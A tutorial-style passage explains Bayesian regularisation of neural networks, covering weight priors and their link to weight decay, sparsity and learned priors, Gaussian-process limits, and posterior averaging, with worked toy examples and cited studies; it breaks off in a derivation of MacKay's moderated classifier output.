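# Bayesian regularisation of neural networks: priors over weights and averaging over the posterior

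## Likelihood, prior, posterior and prediction for a neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what function it computes. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of those weights. Bayesian training starts from a distribution over settings that seem plausible before any data arrive and updates it using the training data. The network then predicts by averaging over the settings that remain plausible.

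Researchers have pursued this approach since the early 1990s, partly to get error bars on predictions and partly to reduce overfitting, which happens when a flexible network fits the noise in its training data and so does worse on new data. Any technique that reduces overfitting is a form of regularisation. The exact Bayesian average is infeasible to compute for all but tiny networks, so practical methods approximate it. Almost every experiment in the field therefore raises the question of how much of a measured gain or failure comes from the Bayesian model and how much from the approximation.

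### A network as a conditional distribution

A network computes a function f(x, w) of an input x and weights w. In the standard form that Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe, each layer takes linear combinations of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a fixed nonlinear function. To make this a probabilistic model, one adds a rule that turns the output into a distribution over labels, p(y | x, w). In classification the network's outputs, once normalised, are the class probabilities. In regression, where the label is a real number, the usual assumption is that the label equals the output plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

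p(y | x, w) ∝ exp( −(y − f(x, w))² / 2σ² )

Multiplying these terms over the N training examples, together called D, gives the likelihood p(D | w), the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the observed labels. Ordinary training maximises the likelihood, or equivalently minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL(w) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

For Gaussian noise of known variance, the negative log-likelihood is the squared error, up to scaling and a constant. For classification, it is the cross-entropy loss. So a conventional network trained with either loss already has an implicit likelihood.

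Overfitting shows up as a gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on test data not used in training. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (1993), the statistician Radford Neal trained a network with 16 hidden units to predict the position of a robot arm from 200 noisy examples. Without any penalty on the weights, the test error fell at first and then rose as training went on.

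A much smaller network is enough to see where the trouble comes from. Take

f(x) = w₁ tanh(w₂ x)

where w₁ sets the height of the curve and w₂ its steepness. The interactive tutorial *Bayesian Neural Networks* uses this network because a flat picture can show its whole weight space. Suppose the training data are two points, y = 1 at x = 1 and y = −1 at x = −1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Since tanh is an odd function, both points impose the same condition, w₁ tanh(w₂) = 1, and a whole curve of weight settings meets it exactly. Here are four of them.

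| w₂ | w₁ | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.03 | 1.00 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four have the same training NLL, and further optimisation would not separate them. Their predictions at x = 3 differ by a factor of nearly three.

### Bayes' rule over weights

The Bayesian treatment adds a prior p(w), a probability distribution placed on the weights before any data are in. For the toy network, let both weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

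p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

A weight setting has high posterior density when it fits the labels and was plausible under the prior. The four settings in the table fit equally well, so their posterior densities differ only because of the prior. The density at w₂ = 0.5 is about a third of the density at w₂ = 1, and at w₂ = 3 it is about a fortieth. At w₂ = 0.1, which needs a w₁ of about 10, it is smaller than at w₂ = 1 by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Flipping the signs of both weights leaves the function unchanged, so the posterior has an identical second peak on the other side of the origin.

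One can stop at the top of a peak. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single weight vector with the highest posterior density:

w_MAP = argmax [ log p(D | w) + log p(w) ]

With a Gaussian prior, the second term is the weight-decay penalty of ordinary training. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) therefore treats standard training with weight decay as an approximate MAP baseline for its Bayesian methods. In the toy example, the MAP estimate is close to w₁ = 1.31, w₂ = 0.98, and its output at x = 3 is 1.31. The prior has regularised the fit somewhat, but the MAP estimate still gives only one curve and doesn't show that others fit about as well.

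The full Bayesian prediction keeps those other curves. The posterior predictive, also called the Bayesian model average, is the average of the network's output probabilities over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network, but the average (1/S) Σ p(y | x, wₛ) over S weight vectors drawn from the posterior estimates it. With only two weights, numerical integration works. The average output at x = 3 is about 1.32, almost the same as the MAP output. But the output's standard deviation across the posterior is about 0.07 at x = 1 and about 0.3 at x = 3. The MAP network uses noise of 0.1 at both inputs, so its prediction is far too confident at x = 3.

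The denominator in Bayes' rule has a use of its own. It is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

The physicist David MacKay (1991) distinguished two levels of inference, fitting the weights within a model and then comparing models by their evidence. In the toy example, a prior standard deviation of 1 gives an evidence (here a probability density) of about 0.37. Narrowing the prior to 0.3 reduces it to about 0.000003, because weights that small almost never produce an output near 1. Widening the prior to 10 reduces it to about 0.13, because most of the prior probability is then on curves of the wrong height. The evidence therefore penalises priors that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow, without requiring a validation set.

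### Measuring distance and scoring predictions

Most approximations to the posterior need some measure of how far one distribution is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log( q(w) / p(w) ) dw

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Its value depends on the order of the arguments. If q and p are Gaussians centred on zero with standard deviations 1 and 2, then KL(q ‖ p) is 0.32 and KL(p ‖ q) is 0.81. The divergence penalises the first distribution more for putting probability where the second has little than for thinly covering some of the second's range.

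KL divergence also explains why NLL is a sensible test score. The expected test NLL equals the KL divergence from the true data distribution to the model's predictive distribution, plus a constant that does not depend on the model (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022, *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*). On a large test set, a lower NLL therefore means a predictive distribution closer to the true one in KL divergence.

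Accuracy is cruder. It is the fraction of test cases in which the class with the highest predicted probability is the right one. The expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · | acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ) |

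where n is the number of test cases, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence.

One of these scores can change while another stays the same. Suppose a two-class classifier gets nine of ten cases right and always gives probability 0.99 to the class it picks. Its NLL is 0.47, almost all of it from the single mistake. A second classifier picks the same classes with probability 0.9. Its accuracy is also 90%, but its NLL is 0.33 and its ECE is 0 instead of 0.09. Averaging over networks that disagree tends to have a similar effect, because it makes extreme probabilities less extreme and often leaves the top class unchanged. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) reviews the general result behind this example, that scores such as NLL split into a calibration error and a remainder called refinement,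 which is roughly how well the predictions separate the cases. A method can reduce the calibration error without changing the refinement.

Test NLL and test error can even move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that during part of training the test NLL got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were overfitting while its classifications were still improving, so whether a regulariser helps may depend on which measure is used.

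ECE needs the most care when reported alone, because a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies can reach an ECE of zero (*JUCAL*, 2026). A low ECE is therefore informative only alongside accuracy or NLL.

### Three early ways round the integral

The main approximations date from the early 1990s. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) approximated the posterior around a trained solution with a Gaussian. He used the evidence calculated this way to set weight-decay strengths and compare architectures, and reported that the evidence correlated well with generalisation when the model suited the problem.

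*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) treats regularisation as data compression. A sender communicates the labels of a data set by sending a network's weights and the corrections to its errors. Noisy weights take fewer bits to send than precise ones, and the description length of a noisy weight is the KL divergence between its distribution and the prior. Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a network with 521 weights, trained on 105 molecules. On a scale where guessing the mean scores 1, the test error was 0.967 without a penalty, 0.317 with tuned weight decay and 0.286 with their method. They called it a "serious embarrassment" that the solution with the shortest total description scored about 1, no better than guessing the mean.

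In his 1992 report *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, Neal drew weights from the posterior itself with the algorithm now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). This method can approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as computing time allows. In his thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, which became a book in 1996, he reported good results from large networks on small data sets. He concluded, contrary to ordinary practice, that with Bayesian learning one need not shrink the network to suit the amount of data.

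### Model, approximation and test score

The Bayesian model consists of the network architecture, the likelihood and the prior. Together with the training data, these determine one exact posterior and one exact posterior predictive. An approximation is a distribution that a computer calculates in place of either one. A test score measures how well the resulting predictions match held-out labels. Even in very simple cases, a good score does not show that the approximation is close to the exact posterior.

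Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, trained a network with 50 hidden units on data from a smooth curve, with a gap in the middle of the inputs. Long HMC runs, used as the near-exact posterior, gave wide error bars across the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation, an approximation that takes less compute, gave the same average curve with much narrower bars. The true curve happened to lie within those narrow bars, so probabilistic backpropagation got a better test NLL than HMC, 0.25 against 0.42. HMC scored worse because the prior and architecture made the model more flexible than the data required.

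Deshpande and colleagues produced the same reversal with a straight-line model. They fitted a model that assumed constant noise to data whose noise grew with x, then gradually widened an accurate approximation of the posterior, and the test score kept improving. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. The best-scoring approximation gave a range of −0.29 to 1.99, which is too wide to tell whether there was a slope.

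Confusing the model with its approximation can also lead researchers to blame the prior for a disappointing result that may come from the approximation. Cheng and colleagues combined four families of prior with several approximation methods on three image-classification benchmarks. Within any one method, the choice of prior family made little difference, and the choice of method usually mattered more. A score for "a Bayesian neural network" is therefore uninformative unless the reader knows how its makers approximated the posterior. The study kept the prior settings fixed and tested only simple families, so it hardly shows that priors are unimportant.

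Yao and colleagues addressed this by constructing data on which the exact posterior predicts well, so that a bad score does indicate a bad approximation. On one such regression task, HMC had a test NLL of 1.40, and a method that treats the weights as independent had 41.12. The ranking was still imperfect, because a sampler that uses small batches of data had 1.27, nominally better than the HMC runs used as the ground truth, though the difference was well within the error bars.

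## How a prior over weights regularises

### From a Gaussian prior to weight decay

The most common prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a shared variance. From here on, σ² means that variance, not the variance of the label noise. Minus the log density of one weight is then w²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and taking minus the logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

−log p(w | D) = N · NLL(w) + ‖w‖² / (2σ²) + constant

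where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and N · NLL(w) is the loss summed over the N training examples. Training code usually works with the mean loss, so divide by N:

NLL(w) + ‖w‖² / (2Nσ²)

Maximising the posterior under a zero-mean Gaussian prior with variance σ² on each weight is equivalent to ordinary training with weight decay. Adding a penalty of λ‖w‖² to the mean negative log-likelihood over N training examples implies a prior variance of σ² = 1/(2Nλ).

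The implied priors can be surprisingly narrow. With 50,000 training examples and a penalty of 0.002‖w‖², σ² is 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07. A common default in Bayesian work is σ² = 1, which corresponds to a λ of 0.00001, a penalty 200 times weaker. Anyone who compares a conventional network at the first setting with a Bayesian one at the second has changed the model as well as the training method. (Some software defines the penalty as λ‖w‖²/2, which doubles the implied variance.)

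With σ² fixed, the formula's penalty on the mean loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N as data accumulate, so the likelihood gradually outweighs the prior. If λ instead stays at 0.002 while the data set grows to 500,000 examples, the implied σ² falls to 0.0005. The prior has become narrower only because there are more data, which makes little sense as a statement of belief.

To see how the penalty reduces overfitting, take a single weight and suppose the summed loss is a parabola around its best-fitting value ŵ, with curvature h. The MAP estimate is then

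w_MAP = ŵ · h / (h + 1/σ²)

With σ² = 0.005, 1/σ² is 200, so the weight keeps 91% of its fitted value if the curvature is 2,000 and 9% if it is 20. The prior has most effect on weights that the data barely constrain, which are also the ones that noise in the labels can move furthest. σ² sets the strength of this effect, and one can choose it with a validation set or, as MacKay did, with the evidence.

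### Laplace and sparsity priors

Other priors give other penalties. A Laplace prior has density (1/(2b)) exp(−|w|/b), so it adds Σ|w|/b to the summed loss. This is the L1 penalty used in lasso regression.

With both variances set to 1, a Gaussian prior penalises large weights more than a Laplace prior does, and small weights less. For a weight of 5, the penalty is 12.5 under the Gaussian and 7.1 under the Laplace. For a weight of 0.1, it is 0.005 and 0.14. The Gaussian prior's pull towards zero weakens as the weight shrinks. The Laplace prior's pull stays at 1/b, where b is its scale, so the MAP estimate sets a weight to exactly zero unless the data pull it away more strongly. Weights drawn from the posterior are small but not exactly zero, because the Laplace prior gives the single value zero no probability, and so the posterior doesn't either.

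A prior that allows weights to be exactly zero needs a point mass at zero. *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals* (Cui, Havulinna and colleagues, 2021) describes the spike-and-slab prior, which does this with a switch τᵢ for each input or hidden unit i. With probability p, the switch is on and the weights leaving the unit have a Gaussian distribution (the slab). Otherwise, they are all zero (the spike). The horseshoe prior is a continuous alternative. Each weight is Gaussian given its scale, and the scale has a heavy-tailed prior, so most weights end up close to zero while a few stay large.

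Cui and colleagues were motivated by genetics, where perhaps a small fraction of thousands of inputs matters and a single gene may explain 1% of the variation in a trait. They noticed that independent switches imply a strong belief about how many inputs are relevant. With 1,000 inputs and p = 0.05, that number follows a binomial distribution with mean 50 and a standard deviation of only 7. They instead put a distribution directly on the number, for example one that is flat between two plausible limits. This makes the switches depend on each other, so including the right inputs makes it easier to drop the wrong ones. On public data sets and a genetics problem, they report better prediction than with existing priors, and often better than with tuning by cross-validation.

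### The MAP estimate depends on the coordinates

A prior is equivalent to a penalty only in MAP estimation. A drawback of the MAP estimate is that it changes when the same model is described with different variables.

The MAP estimate depends on how the weights are parametrised, as the toy network f(x) = w₁ tanh(w₂x) with unit Gaussian priors shows. Replacing w₂ with u = log w₂, on the peak where both weights are positive, leaves the prior, likelihood and data unchanged. But equal steps in u cover unequal steps in w₂, so the change of variable multiplies the posterior density by w₂. This moves the highest point from w₂ = 0.98 to w₂ = 1.25 and lowers the MAP output at x = 3 from 1.31 to 1.17. The posterior average of the output stays at about 1.32, because an integral has the same value in any coordinates.

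Changing variables from w to u adds log |dw/du| to the log posterior density, which the MAP estimate maximises. The MAP estimate therefore depends partly on the choice of parameterisation, even though the posterior predictive is the same under either one.

In practice, people who rewrite a network in terms of new weights usually put the same Gaussian formula on those weights instead of transforming the old prior. This gives a different prior over functions, and so a different posterior average.

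### The same penalty, seen from the function

A straight line through the origin with slope β can be modelled with a single weight, f(x) = βx, or with two layers and no nonlinearity, f(x) = w₁w₂x, so that β = w₁w₂. Both models can represent the same set of functions.

With a Gaussian prior, the single-weight model pays β²/(2σ²). For the two-layer model the penalty is (w₁² + w₂²)/(2σ²), and many pairs of factors give the same slope. A slope of 4 has a sum of squares of 17 if the factors are 4 and 1, and of 8 if both are 2. Since (|w₁| − |w₂|)² cannot be negative,

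w₁² + w₂² ≥ 2|w₁w₂| = 2|β|

with equality when the factors have the same size. The cheapest way to produce the slope β therefore costs |β|/σ². Squared penalties on the two factors have become an L1 penalty on the function.

The table compares the two MAP slopes when the summed loss is a parabola in β with curvature 10 and σ² = 1.

| Best-fitting slope | MAP slope, single weight | MAP slope, product of two |
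|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.90 |

The two-layer model removes the smallest slope altogether and shrinks the largest one less. The architecture and an ordinary Gaussian prior together produce this sparsity, although neither was chosen for that purpose.

A similar change occurs in the full Bayesian treatment, although the induced prior isn't exactly a Laplace distribution. The product of two independent unit Gaussians has variance 1, like a single unit Gaussian weight, but its distribution is more peaked at zero and has heavier tails. The product lies within 0.1 of zero about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for the single weight, and more than 3 from zero about 2% of the time, compared with 0.3%.

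### What happens with redundant neurons

Real networks have far more weights than they need to represent the function they learn. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) found that a Gaussian prior on such networks balances the layers, spreads weight over redundant neurons and leaves much of the posterior looking like the prior.

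The two-factor argument extends to the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron. The neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged. The likelihood is therefore the same for both settings, but the Gaussian prior density can differ. Without bias terms, the penalty is smallest among such rescalings when the length of the incoming weight vector equals the absolute value of the outgoing weight.

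Kobialka and colleagues also derive a version that holds on average over the whole posterior. Let layer l have d_l weights, collected in the matrix W_l, and let all layers share the prior variance σ². For a ReLU network without biases, the quantity

E‖W_l‖² / σ² − d_l

is the same for every layer. Under the prior alone it would be zero, because the expected squared length of d_l Gaussian weights is d_lσ². So whatever the data do to the expected squared length of one layer, they do by the same amount to all the others.

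Spreading appears when a network has several neurons where one would be enough. In the linear example with M hidden units, the slope is the sum of M products, and the smallest possible penalty is still |β|/σ², however the units divide the slope between them. The best solutions therefore form a continuous surface of equal posterior density. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and p inputs, Kobialka and colleagues show that, close to the corresponding surface, the shares of squared length held by redundant copies of a neuron follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2. For two copies, every split is equally likely when there is one input, while with 99 inputs each copy's share averages half, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

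As the number of hidden units M grows, each weight matters less. In the linear case with the slope fixed at β, the incoming and outgoing weights of one unit each have mean zero and a variance that approaches the prior variance, and their covariance is β/M. For a slope of 1 and 100 units, the covariance is 0.01, so these two weights alone would give almost no sign that the network had been trained on data.

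Roughly speaking, most directions in weight space don't affect the training outputs. A network with 10,000 weights, one output and 1,000 training examples has at least 9,000 independent directions along which small changes leave all the training outputs unchanged to first order. The likelihood is flat along these directions, so the posterior keeps the prior's spread. Kobialka and colleagues call this prior conformity.

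The same argument makes a posterior sample unlike a MAP estimate. The MAP estimate removes any weight that isn't needed to represent the function, whereas a sample with σ² = 1 would have a squared length of about 9,000 from the flat directions alone. Regularisation with a Gaussian prior therefore keeps the sampled weights at the size set by the prior, which needn't be small, unless the data require a different size.

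To check the theory, Kobialka and colleagues ran unusually long simulations, including 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 separate chains for a network with four hidden layers. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior. Those in the first and last layers often didn't, which is consistent with the theory's assumption that networks have no biases. The data still affected the posterior, because the weights had an intricate pattern of correlations that plots of single weights don't show. The proofs mostly concern fully connected ReLU networks, so the support for other architectures comes from experiments. The Dirichlet result applies only near the best solutions.

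### The prior over functions

Since we learn so little from individual weights, it makes more sense to ask which functions are probable under the prior. Each random draw of weights from the prior defines one function, and plotting many of these functions shows what the prior over functions looks like.

Neal worked out what happens to this prior in very wide networks. Take a network with H hidden units,

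f(x) = Σ vₘhₘ(x)

where hₘ(x) is the output of hidden unit m and vₘ its outgoing weight, with mean zero. The variance of f(x) is H times the variance of vₘ times the average of h(x)². Suppose that average is 0.5. With unit-variance weights, the output has a standard deviation of about 7 for 100 hidden units and about 71 for 10,000. "A standard Gaussian prior" therefore describes very different beliefs at different widths. Setting the variance of vₘ to s²/H keeps the output's scale fixed, at 0.7 for s = 1 in both cases.

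With this 1/width scaling, f(x) is a sum of many small independent terms, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian as H grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs. The limit is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that is fully described by its mean and by the covariance between outputs at pairs of inputs:

k(x, x′) = s² · E[ h(x) h(x′) ]

The outgoing weights affect this formula only through their variance. Gaussian, Laplace and uniform distributions with the same variance all give the same limit, and only distributions with tails so heavy that their variance is infinite give a different one. But the choice of nonlinearity changes h and hence the covariance. This is the main theoretical reason to think that architecture may matter more than the shape of the weight distribution.

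An infinitely wide network of this kind cannot adapt its hidden units to the data, because the covariance k is fixed before training. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, consider this a serious objection to the usual priors. They borrow MacKay's description of Gaussian processes as "simple smoothing devices" and argue that researchers who wanted uncertainty estimates have inadvertently given up learned representations. The objection applies in full only to networks of infinite width.

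At finite width, depth makes the prior over a network's outputs less Gaussian. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) reviews results showing that the outputs of a network with Gaussian weights become heavier-tailed as layers are added. The simplest example is the product of two Gaussian weights, w₁w₂, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

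There is also evidence that the prior over functions favours simple ones. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied networks whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones, so that the number of possible functions is finite. He found that the prior probability of a function f is at most roughly

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f))

where K(f) measures the function's complexity, approximately the length in bits of its shortest description. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If a = 1, the falling probability offsets that growth. If a is smaller, complicated functions take over through sheer numbers.

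The variance of the weights controls a. When Mingard increased the variance at initialisation, a fell below 1 and the network generalised worse. In a simplified discrete network, he also found that weight decay strengthened the bias towards simple functions. The prior variance therefore affects this bias as well as the size of the outputs, although functions of a few binary inputs are much simpler than functions of photographs or text.

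### Priors taken from trained weights

One response is to look for a better weight prior. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, ordinary training on small batches) with no penalty on the weights, then examined the resulting weights.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them fairly well. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and neighbouring weights within their 3×3 filters were strongly correlated. In a 20-layer residual network (ResNet) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the weights were heavy-tailed in the early layers and close to Gaussian in the later ones, with spatial correlations throughout.

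Fortuin and colleagues turned these observations into priors. For heavy tails they used the Laplace distribution and the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. For filters they used a Gaussian in which the covariance of two weights falls with the distance d between their pixels:

cov = σ² exp(−d/λ)

Here λ is a length scale, and σ and λ are both set to 1. The correlation is then 0.37 between adjacent weights and 0.06 between weights in opposite corners of the filter. There is also a theoretical reason to use correlated weights. In infinitely wide convolutional networks, sharing filters across an image has no effect if the weights are independent, and correlated weights avoid this.

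To compare the priors, they sampled from the posterior with a minibatch method (SG-MCMC), collecting 300 weight vectors per chain, discarding the first 50 and running five chains for each setting. The results depended on the architecture:

- In fully connected networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the heavy-tailed priors gave lower test error and lower NLL than the Gaussian at temperature 1. Calibration improved on one data set and got worse on the other.
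- In convolutional networks the heavy-tailed priors mostly did worse than the Gaussian, even though the trained weights had heavy tails there too. The correlated prior did better than the independent Gaussian, but only slightly at temperature 1. Its larger gains for the ResNet came at lower temperatures, which are no longer Bayes' rule.

The distribution of trained weights is a useful source of ideas for priors but an unreliable guide to the best one. One difficulty is that SGD solutions are not posterior samples. If Kobialka and colleagues are right, posterior samples from a large network would mostly resemble whichever prior was chosen, so the differences between those samples and trained weights may be due as much to the optimiser as to the data.

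On nine small regression data sets, Fortuin and colleagues found that no prior was consistently best. For the strength of concrete, for instance, the median squared error was 0.80 with the Gaussian prior, 0.96 with the Laplace and 0.73 with the Student-t. These results are weak evidence because the sampler had not explored the posterior properly. A standard diagnostic that should be close to 1 when separate chains agree was between 1.5 and 2.5.

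They also repeated the ResNet comparison with mean-field variational inference, an approximation that treats every weight as independent and needs less computation than sampling. All the priors then performed about equally, and worse than with sampling on every measure except calibration. A crude approximation can evidently hide a difference between priors, so when a study finds that the prior makes no difference, the inference method may be the reason. This caveat also applies to Cheng and colleagues' comparison.

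### Specifying or learning the functions

Another approach is to choose the prior over weights by the functions it produces. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) tunes this prior so that the network's random functions resemble those of a target Gaussian process. This is appealing because a person can say how smooth or variable a function should be, whereas hardly anyone has an opinion about the value of an individual weight.

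Cui and colleagues do something similar with a single summary of the function, the proportion of variance explained:

PVE = 1 − Σ(yₙ − f(xₙ))² / Σ(yₙ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean label. A scientist who expects the inputs to explain around a tenth of the variation writes that down as a distribution. The method then adjusts the scales of the weight prior to minimise the KL divergence between the network's PVE distribution and the stated one. They argue that this is most useful when data are few and noisy, since with plenty of clean data cross-validation finds a good scale anyway.

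Rochussen and Fortuin object that function-space priors are usually Gaussian processes, so the network approximates a simpler model that one could have used directly. They propose learning the prior from many related data sets instead.

Their model keeps a Gaussian prior for the weights but learns its means and covariances. Learning them requires a fast approximate posterior for each data set. Auxiliary networks convert every training example into an artificial target and a noise level for each layer. Given those targets and the weights of the earlier layers, finding a layer's posterior is a linear regression problem with an exact solution. The method samples each layer's weights before computing the posterior for the next layer. Training adjusts the prior and the auxiliary networks together to improve predictions on held-out points and raise a lower bound on the evidence.

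The learned priors were very expressive. When a prior was learned from 100,000 synthetic data sets made from sawtooth curves, a network with random weights drawn from it produced curves that Rochussen and Fortuin describe as almost indistinguishable from the originals. They got similar results for simulated heartbeats, and priors learned from MNIST images generated many recognisable digits. All of these priors were Gaussian, so the usual prior is restrictive far more because it has zero means and no correlations than because it is Gaussian.

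They then used the learned priors to test whether the choice of approximation still matters once the prior is good. They compared six approximation methods, each with a standard and a learned prior, on three kinds of synthetic curve and on rainfall over central Europe. The rainfall data had about 7,300 maps with 3,500 grid points each. For the 16 test maps, the networks were given no observations from Switzerland, so their predictions there depended heavily on the prior. The learned prior almost always improved predictions, but considerable differences between the methods remained, so a good prior did not make up for a poor approximation.

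A learned prior can also overfit if there are few data sets to learn it from. Rochussen and Fortuin tested this by predicting the age of abalone, with two data sets for learning the prior (males and females) and a third for testing (infants). The fully learned prior overfitted, and the best model learned 80% of the prior and kept the rest at its standard values. On a gene expression problem with ten data sets for learning, the best model learned 50%.

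A limitation of this approach is that it needs related data sets. Usually only one data set is available, and Rochussen and Fortuin say that finding a good prior in that case remains an unsolved problem.

### The case for vague Gaussian priors

Other researchers doubt that there is much of a problem, because they think a broad Gaussian prior on the weights, combined with a sensible architecture, already gives a useful prior over functions. The best evidence for this view comes from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which used full-data HMC on modern networks. This took an enormous amount of computation but kept the approximation error unusually small.

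They first varied the variance of a Gaussian prior on CIFAR-10 and on IMDB, a set of film reviews to be labelled positive or negative. Very small variances hurt performance by regularising too strongly. Large ones did little harm, and every variance they tried gave better results than ordinary SGD training. They suggest that a wide prior makes each sampled network overconfident, but that the samples disagree with each other, so their average can still be well calibrated. If so, the robustness comes from averaging, and a MAP estimate with the same prior would not have it.

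On IMDB, they then compared a Gaussian prior with a mixture of two Gaussians and with a logistic prior, which has somewhat heavier tails than the Gaussian.

| Prior | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.304 | 0.024 |

The logistic prior does best on all three measures, consistent with what Fortuin and colleagues found for fully connected networks, but the differences are very small. Each row comes from 80 samples of a single chain, so some of the difference could be sampling noise. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the weight prior in determining a useful prior over functions.

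Their experiment supports a narrower claim. They didn't vary the architecture in this comparison, and all three priors treat the weights as independent and centre them on zero. The priors differ mainly in the shape of the distribution for a single weight, which tends to matter less in wide networks because of the central limit theorem. The priors that Rochussen and Fortuin learned have different means and correlations, and those had a large effect on the functions. The two results are compatible. Swapping one vague, independent prior for another probably won't change much, but a prior that contains real information about the task can help considerably, if there is a source for that information.

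## What averaging over the posterior adds

Ordinary training with weight decay already includes the prior's penalty, so the effect of averaging is the difference between the MAP estimate's predictions and the posterior predictive under the same prior and likelihood. In a linear model the two differ only in their error bars, but in a nonlinear model the predicted values can differ too.

### Linear regression

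Let f(x, w) = w·x, with Gaussian label noise of variance τ² and a Gaussian prior of variance σ² on each weight. Minus the log posterior is then

Σ (yₙ − w·xₙ)² / (2τ²) + ‖w‖² / (2σ²) + constant

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian is also its highest point. If X is the matrix of training inputs and y the vector of labels, that point is

w_MAP = (XᵀX + (τ²/σ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

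which is the solution of ridge regression, or least squares with a squared penalty. Since the output is linear in the weights, its average over the posterior is w_MAP·x at every input. The posterior predictive is a Gaussian with this mean and with variance

τ² + xᵀ (XᵀX/τ² + I/σ²)⁻¹ x

The MAP model has only the first term, label noise. Averaging adds the second term, uncertainty about the weights, but doesn't change any point prediction or squared error.

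Suppose there is one weight, the prior and noise variances are both 1, and three training examples at x = 1 have an average label of 2. The posterior for w then has mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. At x = 4 both methods predict 6, but with a variance of 1 for the MAP model and 5 for the posterior average. If the label is 9, the loss (minus the log probability density) is 5.42 for the MAP model and 2.62 for the posterior average. If the label is 6, the MAP model does better, with a loss of 0.92 against 1.72.

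### Moderated outputs in classification

In classification, uncertainty about the weights also changes the predicted probabilities. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, MacKay (1992) argued that a classifier should average its output over the posterior. He proposed a simple approximation, which he called moderation, and reported that it improved performance.

A two-class network computes a logit a, the log-odds of class 1, and turns it into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Suppose the logit at some input has a Gaussian posterior with mean m and variance s². The average of the logistic function over a Gaussian has no simple formula, but the logistic function is very close to Φ(λa), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and λ² = π/8. This λ gives both curves the same slope at zero. *Bayesian Perceptron* (2020)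 uses the same substitution.

The average of Φ(λa) does have a formula. Φ(λa) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable Z is below λa. With a itself random, Z − λa is Gaussian with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²s², so the probability that it is negative is

Φ( λm / √(1 + λ²s²) )

Turning Φ back into the logistic function gives the moderated output:

p(class 1) ≈ 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵏᵐ), where k = (1 + πs²/8)^(−1/2)

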